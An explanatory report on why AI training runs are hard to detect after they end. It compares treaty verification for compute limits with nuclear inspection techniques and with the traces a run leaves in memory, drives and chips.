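# Why past AI training runs are hard to detect after they end

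## What is a training run, and what would an inspector ask about a past one?

A large AI model is stored as a file of hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets these weights. It repeatedly feeds the model data, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the weights slightly.

Several groups of researchers have proposed treaties under which states would limit the largest of these runs. Any such treaty needs verification, which means ways for one state to check that another is complying, and many people who work on this use nuclear inspection as a model. Work with uranium or plutonium scatters particles that a laboratory can still identify years later, but AI inspectors may not have similar evidence. A training run uses electricity and produces heat and a file, and it is far from clear what an inspector arriving a year later would look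 for.

### What happens during a run

Large-scale training happens on accelerators, specialised chips such as data-centre GPUs that do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. No single chip has enough memory for a large model, so engineers split the model across many chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes from a company that kept one job running for three months on 9,600 GPUs, and it describes the usual ways of dividing the work. Some chips hold different layers of the model, some share slices of the same layer, and groups of chips hold copies of the model and process different data. The chips also store running statistics that help set the size of the next adjustment to the weights, and these take up about six times as much memory as the weights themselves.

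In rough outline, a training step begins with each group of chips taking a batch of text and predicting it piece by piece. Each group compares its predictions with the real text and works backwards to find how each weight should change. The groups then exchange their results, every copy of the model makes the same update, and the next batch begins. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) documents this process on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA chips in 63 servers. The eight chips in each server communicate over one set of links, the servers communicate over another, and a separate network carries data to and from storage. Because all the servers go through each step together, one slow server delays the rest.

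Hardware at this scale fails often, so training systems regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the state of the training process from which work can resume. On the cluster that Lablup studied, the system saved a checkpoint about every 2 hours and 13 minutes during the main phase. The chips, which were otherwise more than 99% busy, paused briefly during each save while about 1.3 terabytes moved from their memory through the servers' main memory to storage. Lablup counted 523 saves over 55 days, and the data in storage grew by about 510 terabytes.

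"Run" is a slightly misleading word, because training can involve many separate jobs. *MoFa* (2025) reports that when Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the job suffered 419 unexpected failures in 54 days. Wan and colleagues show a ten-day stretch on 1,000 GPUs with 28 separate starts, some after faults and some because engineers wanted to change the code or the training strategy. A treaty would have to count the whole chain of jobs together. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, that developers may also move towards continuous training with no clear start or finish.

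### How much computation is involved

The usual measure of a run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that it took. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 of them. A modern accelerator can do around 10^15 per second, so the sum is short:

10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP per second = 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 116,000 chip-days.

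That is 10,000 chips running at full speed for twelve days. Real training never reaches full speed, and at 40% of it the run would take 29 days. Erben and colleagues say a full run typically lasts two to six months.

Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token (a token is a word or fragment of a word). Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes what the organisation calls the largest open and live training run in history, with the main phase due to end on 1 December 2026. The model uses 23 billion of its weights on any one token and trains on 18 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU threshold.

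Frontier runs are far above that. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a newer and higher figure from the New York Times of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 chips almost four months of continuous use.

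Data centres have grown too, and this matters more for inspection than the record-breaking runs do. The largest site that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of about 700,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. At full speed, it could perform 10^25 FLOP in four hours. No developer would spread so small a job over so many chips, since the overhead would cancel most of the gain, but even a tenth of the site at 40% of full speed would need only about four days. If a treaty's threshold stays fixed while sites grow, observers will have less and less time to catch a run at that threshold while it is under way.

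### What exists during the run, and what is left a month later

There is plenty to observe during a training run, but whether any of it helps later depends on the distinction between traces and records. A trace is a physical change that an activity causes whether or not anyone records it, such as warm air above a cooling tower or a uranium particle in a floor crack. A record is information that a person or device stores about the activity, such as a log, an invoice or a meter reading. Heat from a data centre is a trace, and saving a temperature reading creates a record of it.

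An operator can decline to keep a record, delete it, or alter it, so an inspector who relies on one has to ask who has held it since it was made. Traces are valuable against an uncooperative state because nobody chooses whether to leave them. But a trace can fade without anyone erasing it, and most traces of computation fade very fast.

| During the run | Trace or record | A month after the run |
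|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Trace | Gone, unless somebody kept meter readings or bills |
| Heat | Trace | Dispersed into air or water |
| Network traffic between chips | Trace | Gone, unless a device stored counts of it |
| Contents of chip memory | Trace | Probably overwritten by later work |
| Logs and sensor readings | Record | Depends on how long the operator keeps them |
| Checkpoints and final weights | Record | May sit in storage, or be deleted, or be somewhere else |
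| Staff | Neither; they are witnesses | Still alive, though perhaps in other jobs |

Routine data management can leave records incomplete even when nobody has anything to hide. On the cluster that Lablup describes, the monitoring system collected about 751 kinds of measurement from every server every 30 seconds. The training campaign lasted months, but the preserved measurements cover only 55 days of it, even though the operator wanted the data and published an analysis of them. Commercial practice sometimes preserves records instead. According to Wan and colleagues, ByteDance's system stores every change to the training code in a database so that engineers can trace and reproduce it.

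### Three different questions about one site

An inspector at a data centre may want to know what the site can do, what it is doing now, or what it did before the visit. These questions are easy to confuse, and people often use good evidence about one to argue about another.

Capability is the easiest question to answer, because an inspector can count the chips and calculate how much computing they could have done. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, did this for a single month at the largest site of the time. Much of the evidence is visible from outside. *When the World's at Stake*, published by War on the Rocks, points out that data centres and their power sources are physical infrastructure. A figure like Lee's limits what can have happened at a site, but the site might have spent the whole month on inference (running finished models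 to produce outputs). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that favours an international halt, notes in its *Summary* of verification methods that most chips used for inference can also train, so an inventory of hardware does not show what the owner did with it.

Researchers have made real technical progress on identifying present activity. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* reports an experiment in which Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sorted AI workloads into types using only readings that NVIDIA chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, taken once a second. In a two-way classification they were right 98.2% of the time, without seeing the model or its data. An operator trying to fool the classifier would presumably lower that accuracy, and MIRI says that indirect methods of this sort are hard to make robust against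 cheating. The bigger limitation here is that the method needs readings taken during the work, so it can't classify a past workload unless somebody stored them at the time.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to establish, with high probability, whether a chip's owner carried out a forbidden training run in the past few months. The method requires preparation before the run. Special software on each chip saves occasional samples of the weights while the chip works, and the developer keeps the data, settings and checkpoints needed to explain them. This is a serious design for chips that have such software, but it remains an open question whether inspectors could detect past runs on chips that ran without it.

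### Why a treaty cannot avoid the question about the past

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, measured in FLOP, and verify the caps by tracking AI chips. If inspectors had monitored every relevant chip continuously from the first day, nobody would need to reconstruct past runs, because the inspectors' own records would show what each site had done.

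Past training runs are hard to detect if they took place during periods when nobody was monitoring, which can arise in several ways. Parties may have trained models in the months before the treaty took effect. Inspectors may learn of a secret site only after its work is finished. A government may shut inspectors out for half a year and then let them back in. Even a regime that works as planned has gaps if it relies on visits, because a two-month run can fit between annual inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now but adds that it cannot provide continuous monitoring.

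If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, a draft treaty text, would let an international agency monitor declared runs and obtain checkpoints on request, but the agency would not know which checkpoints to request for a run that a state never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, treats undeclared use as a separate problem. Inspectors have to account for the use of the data centres they know about and make sure there are no hidden ones. If they find a hidden site late, they have the site but still don't know what its chips were used for.

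Old violations still matter. Shavit points out that once a forbidden run has produced a model, people can copy its weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. The model the treaty was meant to prevent may already be in use elsewhere, even if the cluster that trained it is now idle or doing innocent work.

### The missing counterpart to nuclear sampling

The comparison with nuclear work comes from Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, which looks for lessons in half a century of arms control. An appendix sets out where the analogy holds and where it fails. One major difference is environmental sampling, the collection of dust, swipes, soil or air to look for material released by nuclear work. Baker writes that centrifuges making weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles, and that "there are no obvious analogues for AI."

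This is one line in a list, and Baker offers it as a judgement without arguing for it at length. Baker is also fairly hopeful about AI treaties overall, concluding that with enough preparation the main foreseeable challenges would shrink to ones that states have managed before. The line is about detecting particles at a distance and does not mention detecting them years later. In the nuclear case the two advantages go together because the same particles both travel and last, but one could exist without the other. Baker's sentence leaves open that a chip might carry some lasting mark of heavy use that an inspector could read with the chip in hand but nobody could detect from outside the site.

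Later work has not produced an obvious analogue either. Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification. Three of them (security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters) have to be in place while the computation happens. The other three (whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies) can provide evidence about past computation, but through testimony and documents. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 tools used by the International Atomic Energy Agency for possible use on AI. The three Krawec discusses, a database of public sources, voluntary reporting and hardware inventories, are all kinds of record. MIRI suggests activity logs, repeating a sample of the work on trusted machines, and watching power and network patterns. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate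 Military AI Risks* (2026) argues more broadly that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts can check independently and that AI has nothing similar, though its concern is foreseeing harmful behaviour, not reconstructing old runs.

The absence of a physical trace from these proposals is some evidence that no usable one exists, but weaker evidence than a list of recent reports might suggest. The proposals are mostly designs for monitoring future runs, and someone designing a monitoring system has little reason to search used servers for traces of old ones. A physical trace could be missing from the proposals because it does not exist, because it is too faint or ambiguous to be worth proposing, or because few people have looked.

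## How can nuclear inspectors detect work that ended years ago?

Inspectors can detect old nuclear work because it releases particles that nobody can fully contain, and the mix of atoms in those particles barely changes in a human lifetime. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states keep their nuclear material out of weapons, has used such particles since the 1990s to test governments' accounts of their past nuclear work. Inspectors have caught several governments in false statements this way. The method has also left some questions unresolved for decades, and its failures help show what properties a lasting trace of an AI training run would need.

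### Where the particles come from

Mined uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. These are isotopes, forms of uranium with almost identical chemistry but slightly different masses. Uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction far more easily, and raising its share is called enrichment. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and bombs typically use about 90%.

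In a centrifuge plant, operators spin uranium as a gas so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. Each machine changes the isotope mix only slightly, so the gas passes through many in a row. Whenever somebody connects a cylinder, changes a valve or opens a machine for repair, a little gas escapes. It reacts with moisture in the air and forms solid specks around a thousandth of a millimetre across. Each speck keeps the isotope mix the gas had at that point in the plant.

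Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Workers extract it by reprocessing the used fuel, which means cutting it up, dissolving it in acid and separating the plutonium chemically. Dust and droplets from this work settle on walls, ducts and tools. Every process releases small amounts of material, however leak-tight it is, according to *Environmental sample analysis* by the Joint Research Centre, a European Commission laboratory that studies such particles.

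Cleaning a nuclear facility can leave enough material for inspectors to detect. In the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, Stephan Vogt, the head of the agency's sampling laboratory, compares a nuclear facility to a kitchen, where some dust always remains. The laboratory's instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. If a clean-up removes 99.99% of one gram of uranium dust, the remaining tenth of a milligram is a hundred million times that limit. The inspector still has to collect some of this dust, but needs very little.

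### From a cotton cloth to an isotope ratio

Inspectors wipe dusty surfaces with cotton cloths ten centimetres square to collect particles. IAEA inspectors first did this in Iraq, where bombing in 1991 had left nothing to sample in the usual way. The kit now comes sealed from a clean room with fresh gloves, bags and six to ten cloths, because a few stray particles from elsewhere could lead to a false accusation. Laboratory staff remove any sign of which country a cloth came from before sending it to partner laboratories abroad. According to the IAEA's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), they also include blank cloths and cloths with known amounts of material, to catch laboratories that miss material or report material that isn't there.

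Spectroscopy (2025) describes two ways a laboratory can analyze the cloth. In bulk analysis, chemists burn the whole cloth, dissolve the ash, and measure the total uranium and plutonium and their isotope ratios. In particle analysis, they pick out individual specks and measure each one.

Particle analysis matters most when someone has hidden a forbidden activity inside a permitted one. Suppose a cloth holds 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, 999 of them natural and one enriched to 90% uranium-235. The average is about 0.81% uranium-235, close enough to the natural 0.72% that an analyst might overlook the difference. If the analyst measures the particles separately, the enriched one is unmistakable.

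Analysts measure single particles with secondary ion mass spectrometry. A beam of ions strikes the sample and knocks charged atoms loose. A magnet then bends the paths of lighter atoms more sharply than those of heavier ones, so the instrument can count each isotope separately. At the Joint Research Centre, a first scan finds the uranium specks among millions of ordinary dust particles and roughly measures the enrichment of each speck. The analysts then aim a finer beam at single specks and measure all the uranium isotopes at once. The whole analysis can take less than a day.

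These ratios identify the process because ordinary chemistry and weather hardly affect them. Dissolving, heating or burying uranium leaves the proportion of uranium-235 practically the same. A speck with 60% uranium-235 must therefore have come from an enrichment plant, although not necessarily one in the country where the inspector found it. A share below the natural level usually means the uranium was left over from enrichment. Uranium-236 is almost absent from nature and forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so finding it suggests that some of the uranium has been in a reactor. In plutonium, the proportion of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor, and weapons programmes prefer a low proportion.

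Some specks have the natural isotope mix but a form that does not occur in ore. The IAEA calls these natural uranium of anthropogenic (human-made) origin. They are weaker evidence because they show that somebody processed uranium but not that anybody enriched it.

### Why the evidence lasts, and how it can give a date

Radioactive atoms decay into other atoms, and an isotope's half-life is the time it takes for half of its atoms to do so. The isotopes that matter most in dust from enrichment and reprocessing have half-lives far longer than any treaty has lasted.

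| Isotope | Typical source | Half-life | Left after 1 year | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 | Ore; enrichment raises its share | 704 million years | Practically all | Practically all |
| Plutonium-239 | Reactor fuel | 24,100 years | Practically all | 99.97% |
| Caesium-137 | Splitting atoms in a reactor or bomb | 30 years | 98% | 79% |
| Plutonium-241 | Reactor fuel | 14.3 years | 95% | 62% |
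| Cerium-144 | Splitting atoms in a reactor or bomb | 285 days | 41% | 0.01% |
| Argon-37 | Neutrons from an underground explosion striking calcium in rock | 35 days | 0.07% | None |
| Xenon-133 | Splitting atoms in a reactor or bomb | 5.2 days | Practically none | None |

The isotopes that decay at a middling pace are useful as clocks. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241, which is a different element, so reprocessing removes it. From that moment americium builds up again at a known rate. Let R be the number of americium-241 atoms for each plutonium-241 atom that remains. To a good approximation,

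years since purification = 14.3 × log₂(1 + R).

An R of 0.10 means the plutonium went through chemical separation about two years ago, and an R of 0.16 means about three. The IAEA describes a similar method for swipes from the shielded rooms where workers once handled used fuel. Analysts compare short-lived fission products such as cerium-144 with caesium-137, and the ratio falls over time.

These clocks can give the wrong age. Plutonium will look older than it is if chemists left some americium in it, and a mixture of two batches can give an age that matches neither.

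Uranium is much harder to date. Its isotopes decay so slowly that it remains durable evidence, but they also leave few decay products to count. One common method measures how much uranium-234 has decayed into thorium-230. A speck of natural uranium oxide one thousandth of a millimetre across contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, of which about 700,000 are uranium-234. Twenty years after purification, only about 40 of those have become thorium.

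### North Korea's plutonium in 1992

The americium clock produced one of the earliest successes. In 1992 North Korea gave the IAEA its first account of its nuclear material, saying it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors swiped surfaces at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant and sent the samples for analysis.

The americium indicated several separations between 1989 and 1991, whereas a single separation in 1990 would have given every sample the same age. The isotope mix of the plutonium that North Korea presented also didn't match that of the plutonium in the waste, which suggested that other plutonium and other waste existed. Inspectors learned all this from traces of work that was one to three years old, in a building that North Korea had opened to them.

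The samples showed that North Korea's declared history was false, but the IAEA could not tell from them whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. Other governments most wanted to know this, because a bomb needs several kilograms. In early 1993 the agency asked to examine two sites that it suspected of holding waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency could not establish the true history without access that only North Korea could give.

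### Iran: a refurbished workshop and four old sites

In 2003 IAEA inspectors wanted to take samples from Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran where Iran said it had made centrifuge parts but had never used uranium. Iran delayed the sampling until August. By then the inspectors could see that the building had been extensively altered since their first visit in March. They still found particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002.

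The highly enriched particles looked even worse, because they suggested that Iran had made or acquired material close to weapons grade. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In 2005 the IAEA analysed parts from Pakistan, the original source, and the results on balance supported Iran's explanation for most of these particles. Sampling had correctly exposed the secret tests, but if inspectors had assumed that every particle was produced locally, they would also have accused Iran of making highly enriched uranium at that site, which it probably had not done.

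A second investigation began in 2019 and covered four locations connected with much older work. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes what the agency found at each.

Varamin is the best example of how long particles can last. The IAEA assesses that Iran ran a secret pilot plant there from 1999 to 2003, which processed uranium ore and converted it into other chemical forms. Most of the buildings were demolished in 2004. Samples that inspectors took in August 2020, sixteen years later, contained human-made uranium particles consistent with uranium conversion. The reported results do not date the particles, so the agency's chronology also depends on other information.

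Turquzabad was a storage site in Tehran. Israel's prime minister named it in a speech at the United Nations in September 2018, and satellite images from early November onward showed people scraping and landscaping the ground. Inspectors arrived in February 2019 and still found several kinds of particle, including low-enriched uranium with a detectable amount of uranium-236. Not all of them could have come from the work that the IAEA believes took place at Varamin. The agency concluded that containers at the site had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both, and that some had left intact for an unknown destination.

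Inspectors found depleted uranium at Marivan in 2020. Iran later offered a possible explanation, and in 2023 the IAEA stopped treating the matter as outstanding, but it still believed Iran had done undeclared work there.

The fourth location, Lavisan-Shian, shows that clean-up can sometimes succeed. Iran cleared and levelled it in 2003 and 2004. The IAEA visited in 2004, and in 2021 it judged that another visit would have no verification value. Without particles from a new inspection, it still concluded that people there had drilled and processed a disc of uranium metal. But clearing a whole site is expensive and conspicuous. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, recount that the IAEA asked for its 2004 visit after their institute had published satellite pictures of the clearance.

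In May 2025 the IAEA reported its overall conclusions. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes its finding that three of the locations belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s. Albright and colleagues identify the three as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, and say the IAEA believes that what was left was stored at Turquzabad. Iran rejected the findings and said its security authorities had found clues that sabotage had contaminated the sites. Sabotage would not easily explain why the particles fit so well with the agency's other information, but the particles alone cannot show who put them there.

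Swipes could not measure quantities of uranium, so the IAEA relied on weighing and bookkeeping. Iran had dissolved a collection of uranium metal and solid waste, and the agency compared the uranium in it with what Iran had declared twenty years earlier. The amounts did not match, and measurement error could not explain the shortfall. Albright and colleagues put the undeclared metal at about 10 kilograms and say the agency cannot tell whether Iran used it up, mixed it with declared material or still has it.

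### Syria: eighteen years to a firm answer

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. Over the next seven weeks, Syria took away much of the equipment, demolished what was left of the building and buried it. Inspectors visited and took samples in June 2008. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that the samples contained human-made particles of natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel.

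Each of these findings was open to dispute. Syria said that the uranium came from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution, but it could not determine their origin. The graphite specks were too small to be tested for the purity a reactor requires. The steel was suitable for a reactor but also for many other uses.

The agency nevertheless concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and much of its evidence did not come from dust. The building's dimensions matched those of a North Korean reactor. Photographs showed a thick cylindrical shield and a pool for used fuel. The pumps could supply enough river water to cool 25 megawatts, far more than the missile facility that Syria described would need. According to the original allegation, the reactor had never operated and nobody had yet loaded it with nuclear material,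 so inspectors had little reason to expect the heavy contamination found at a working plant.

In 2024, under the same government, inspectors sampled three other locations that they thought were connected to the reactor. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that these too contained human-made uranium particles. The decisive evidence came after the government fell, when the new authorities wrote to the IAEA in July 2026 about an undeclared site. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach the hidden material. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that they found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes of fuel rods.

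At Dair Alzour itself, excavation exposed the cooling system. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes the confidential report in which the IAEA finally treated the reactor's existence as established. Some of the history was still missing. In *Syria* (2026), a statement to the IAEA's board that September, Farrey looked forward to learning where the uranium had come from.

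Uranium particles gave inspectors reason to keep investigating the Syrian case, but did not settle it. Inspectors' instruments can detect a trillionth of a gram of uranium, but they did not help find 73 tonnes of it because no inspector knew where to look.

### Nuclear archaeology: measuring a reactor's lifetime output

The structure of a reactor can give inspectors a much better estimate of how much weapons material it produced than dust can. Nuclear archaeology is the study of permanent physical changes in old facilities to make such estimates. Its best-established technique applies to reactors with graphite cores, including the one at Yongbyon. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States began developing the technique in the early 1990s.

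Graphite contains tiny impurities, one of which is boron. Natural boron is about 20% boron-10 and 80% boron-11. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly reacts. As the reactor runs, the ratio between them falls. If R₀ is the natural ratio, R the ratio in an old piece of graphite, and σ a number expressing how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons, then

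total neutron exposure = ln(R₀ / R) ÷ σ.

The same neutrons turn uranium-238 in the nearby fuel into plutonium, so analysts can use a model of the reactor to convert the neutron exposure at each sampled point into local plutonium production. They then fit a three-dimensional pattern to these points and sum it over the whole core to estimate total production. In a reactor that has operated for a long time, the boron-10 runs out, so they measure impurities that change more slowly, such as titanium.

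The starting ratio is the one found in nature, so analysts don't need measurements from when the graphite was new. Gesh (2004) explains in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* that the method also works without a detailed operating history, although having one reduces the uncertainty. Analysts don't need the fuel either, because the evidence is in the graphite, which stays in the reactor.

Researchers generally report that the isotope ratio method can estimate a reactor's plutonium production to within a few per cent when they can take graphite from well-chosen places. For a reactor that made 50 kilograms of plutonium, an error of 3% is 1.5 kilograms, less than a bomb's worth. The United States produced about 90 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, and 3% of that is 2.7 tonnes, enough for hundreds of bombs. The method therefore suits a small programme much better than a large one. In *Uncertainty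 Quantification of Plutonium Production Estimates Using the Isotope Ratio Method*, Jung and Göttsche simulate how different sources of error affect the result for the Yongbyon reactor and for a Canadian heavy-water design. They argue that inspectors need robust error estimates to tell whether a state's declaration is consistent with the measurements.

A related idea is to test depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment. The ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 in a container can show whether the plant was making reactor fuel or material for bombs when it filled the container. As with graphite, the state must let inspectors take samples, and the results cover only the reactors and containers they know about.

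### When inspectors come too late or to the wrong place

Inspectors can swipe only surfaces they can reach, so sampling usually confirms or refutes a suspicion that came from somewhere else. According to Baker's comparison of nuclear and AI treaties, the IAEA looks for secret sites by combining tips volunteered by national intelligence agencies with its own more limited information. The older inspection system concentrated on sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

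Governments can also keep inspectors out. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Iran had not let the IAEA into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. The IAEA (2026) had told Iran in January that without declarations and access it could not rule out that the material had been diverted. Particles will still be in the rubble if inspectors return, but they will be little help in finding the uranium if it has been moved.

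Some nuclear signals disappear almost as quickly as the heat from a data centre. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves that pass in minutes. It also creates radioactive gases, which can seep up through cracks because they react with almost nothing. Monitoring stations look for xenon-133, and inspectors on the ground could also look for argon-37. In April 2013 a station in Japan detected radioactive xenon that was probably from a North Korean test 55 days earlier. By then less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 was left, and a year after a test there would be nothing to find.

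Xenon-133 also comes from power reactors and factories that make medical isotopes, so a single reading may be ambiguous. The test-ban system deals with such signals through continuous monitoring by an international network, which Baker puts at 300 stations. A bomb leaves long-lived debris underground, but an inspector would have to drill in the right place to get it.

### What makes a trace useful afterwards

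The nuclear cases suggest four properties to look for in physical evidence of past work: the forbidden act unavoidably releases it, it lasts, it is specific to that act, and it is hard to remove completely. Few traces have all four, and a trace that lacks one can fail as evidence even if it has the other three.

Nuclear work unavoidably releases particles, while records survive only if operators keep them. South Africa's operators did, and their records helped inspectors reconstruct the country's uranium production. How late inspectors can arrive depends on how long the traces last. Particles were still detectable at Varamin sixteen years after the work ended, whereas xenon would be detectable for only a matter of weeks.

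Isotope measurements bear directly on compliance because enriching uranium changes the quantity that a treaty restricts. The natural uranium at Dair Alzour was less specific evidence, and the graphite and steel were less specific still. Even a trace that identifies the act may not show where, when or by whom it was done. At Kalaye Electric, for example, highly enriched uranium could not establish who had enriched it.

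How hard it is to remove evidence depends mostly on how many traces there are. A plant sheds a huge number of particles into places that nobody records, and an inspector may need only a handful. Partial cleaning therefore achieves little, and thorough cleaning can mean removing the building and the soil beneath it. If the evidence is in one known object, however, a state can destroy that object or refuse to hand it over.

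Heat from a training run is as unavoidable as dust from a centrifuge plant, but it does not last. It is also not specific to training, since a chip gives off much the same heat when it runs a finished model.

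## What physical changes does a training run leave in the hardware?

Heat from a training run leaves a data centre quickly, but the run also leaves charge in memory chips and data on drives, and it wears the accelerators down slightly. These traces last from seconds to years. Inspectors would need access to the equipment to examine them, so the traces could help only at sites that inspectors have already found.

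### Charge in working memory

While an accelerator trains a model, its memory holds both the model's weights and running statistics about the training. Inference doesn't use those statistics, so a copy of the memory made during training would be excellent evidence that training took place.

An accelerator's main memory is a kind of DRAM, which stores each bit by charging or not charging a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the hardware rewrites every cell at intervals of milliseconds. When the power goes off, the rewriting stops and each cell drifts to a resting value of 0 or 1 that depends on its wiring.

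A computer's memory can hold data for seconds after the computer stops rewriting it, though most security experts used to assume the data vanished almost at once. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) tested six PCs made between 1999 and 2007. They filled parts of the memory with a random pattern, stopped the rewriting for a set time, and counted the wrong bits. Once half the bits are wrong, the pattern is lost, because random guesses would match it equally well. At normal operating temperatures, the memory that faded fastest reached that point in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average.

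Cooling a memory chip slows the loss of its data after the power is cut. At about −50 °C, typically fewer than 1% of bits had changed after ten minutes, and one module lost only 0.17% of its bits during an hour in liquid nitrogen. Even with 10% of the bits wrong, Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key of a common encryption type within a few seconds.

Inspectors who seized a running machine could in theory preserve its memory by cooling it, but cooling cannot restore charge that leaked away weeks earlier. To be readable after a month without cooling, accelerator memory would have to hold its charge about 74,000 times as long as the memory that faded most slowly in those PCs.

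An accelerator's memory may well hold data for less time after power is cut than the PC memory Halderman and colleagues tested. They found that newer, denser memory tended to decay faster. They could also move memory modules from one PC to another, whereas an accelerator's memory usually sits in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA, the largest maker of accelerators, says in the manual for its monitoring tool that its GPUs scrub their memory when the driver (the software that operates the chip) starts up with error correction switched on. Some of its GPUs can also encrypt their memory. Usually these obstacles don't matter, because the owner has already overwritten the data by loading another job.

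### Deleted files on drives

Drives hold data without power. Deleting a file typically removes its entry from an index and marks the space as free, but the contents often remain until something overwrites them.

Flash drives can also keep old copies of data that the computer cannot access directly. A flash drive can't overwrite a small piece of data in place, so it writes the new version elsewhere and later erases the whole block containing the old one. It also has spare capacity that the computer cannot address directly, where old data can survive even after the computer has sent a new version.

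A recovered checkpoint would be strong evidence, since it often contains the running statistics that distinguish training from inference in working memory. A fragment would be harder to use. Large storage systems split files across many drives, and an investigator with a few million numbers from one drive might be able to tell that somebody stored part of a model, but not which model or where it was trained.

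All this evidence survives only if the owner neglects to remove it. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards agency NIST, defines sanitisation as making access to the data on a drive infeasible "for a given level of effort". If the drive encrypts everything, for instance, destroying the key leaves only data that looks like noise. An inspector should therefore expect to recover nothing from a properly sanitised drive. The owner can also remove the drive. A model with 535 billion weights, the size of Open Athena's, takes up about 1.07 terabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a single ordinary drive.

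Drives are easy for the operator to find, unlike the dust in a nuclear plant. A blank drive also proves little about intent, because companies routinely wipe drives before reusing or selling them.

### How chips age

Transistors are switches that a voltage turns on and off. The voltage acts through a very thin insulating layer, and over time some charge becomes trapped in or near that layer. The transistor then needs slightly more voltage to switch and switches more slowly. Engineers call this bias temperature instability. Heat and high voltage speed it up. When the voltage goes away, some of the trapped charge escapes and the transistor partly recovers.

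Other kinds of wear are more permanent. Fast-moving electrons can damage a transistor as it switches, an effect called hot-carrier injection. A strong current also causes electromigration, gradually pushing atoms along the metal wiring until a wire thins or breaks, and rest does little to reverse this.

A simple ageing sensor is the ring oscillator, which *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025) describes in a review of ways to make chips last longer. It consists of an odd number of inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, connected in a loop. Because the number is odd, the loop can never settle, and a signal keeps circling. If there are N inverters and each takes time d to respond, then

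frequency = 1 ÷ (2 × N × d).

As the transistors slow down, the delay d grows and the frequency falls. An inspector who knows the chip's original frequency can work out from the drop how much the chip has aged.

Most research on measuring chip wear comes from efforts to detect counterfeits, because dishonest sellers take old chips from scrap and sell them as new. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reports that ring-oscillator sensors can identify used chips with more than 99% accuracy after a month of moderate use, but that no known systems include such sensors.

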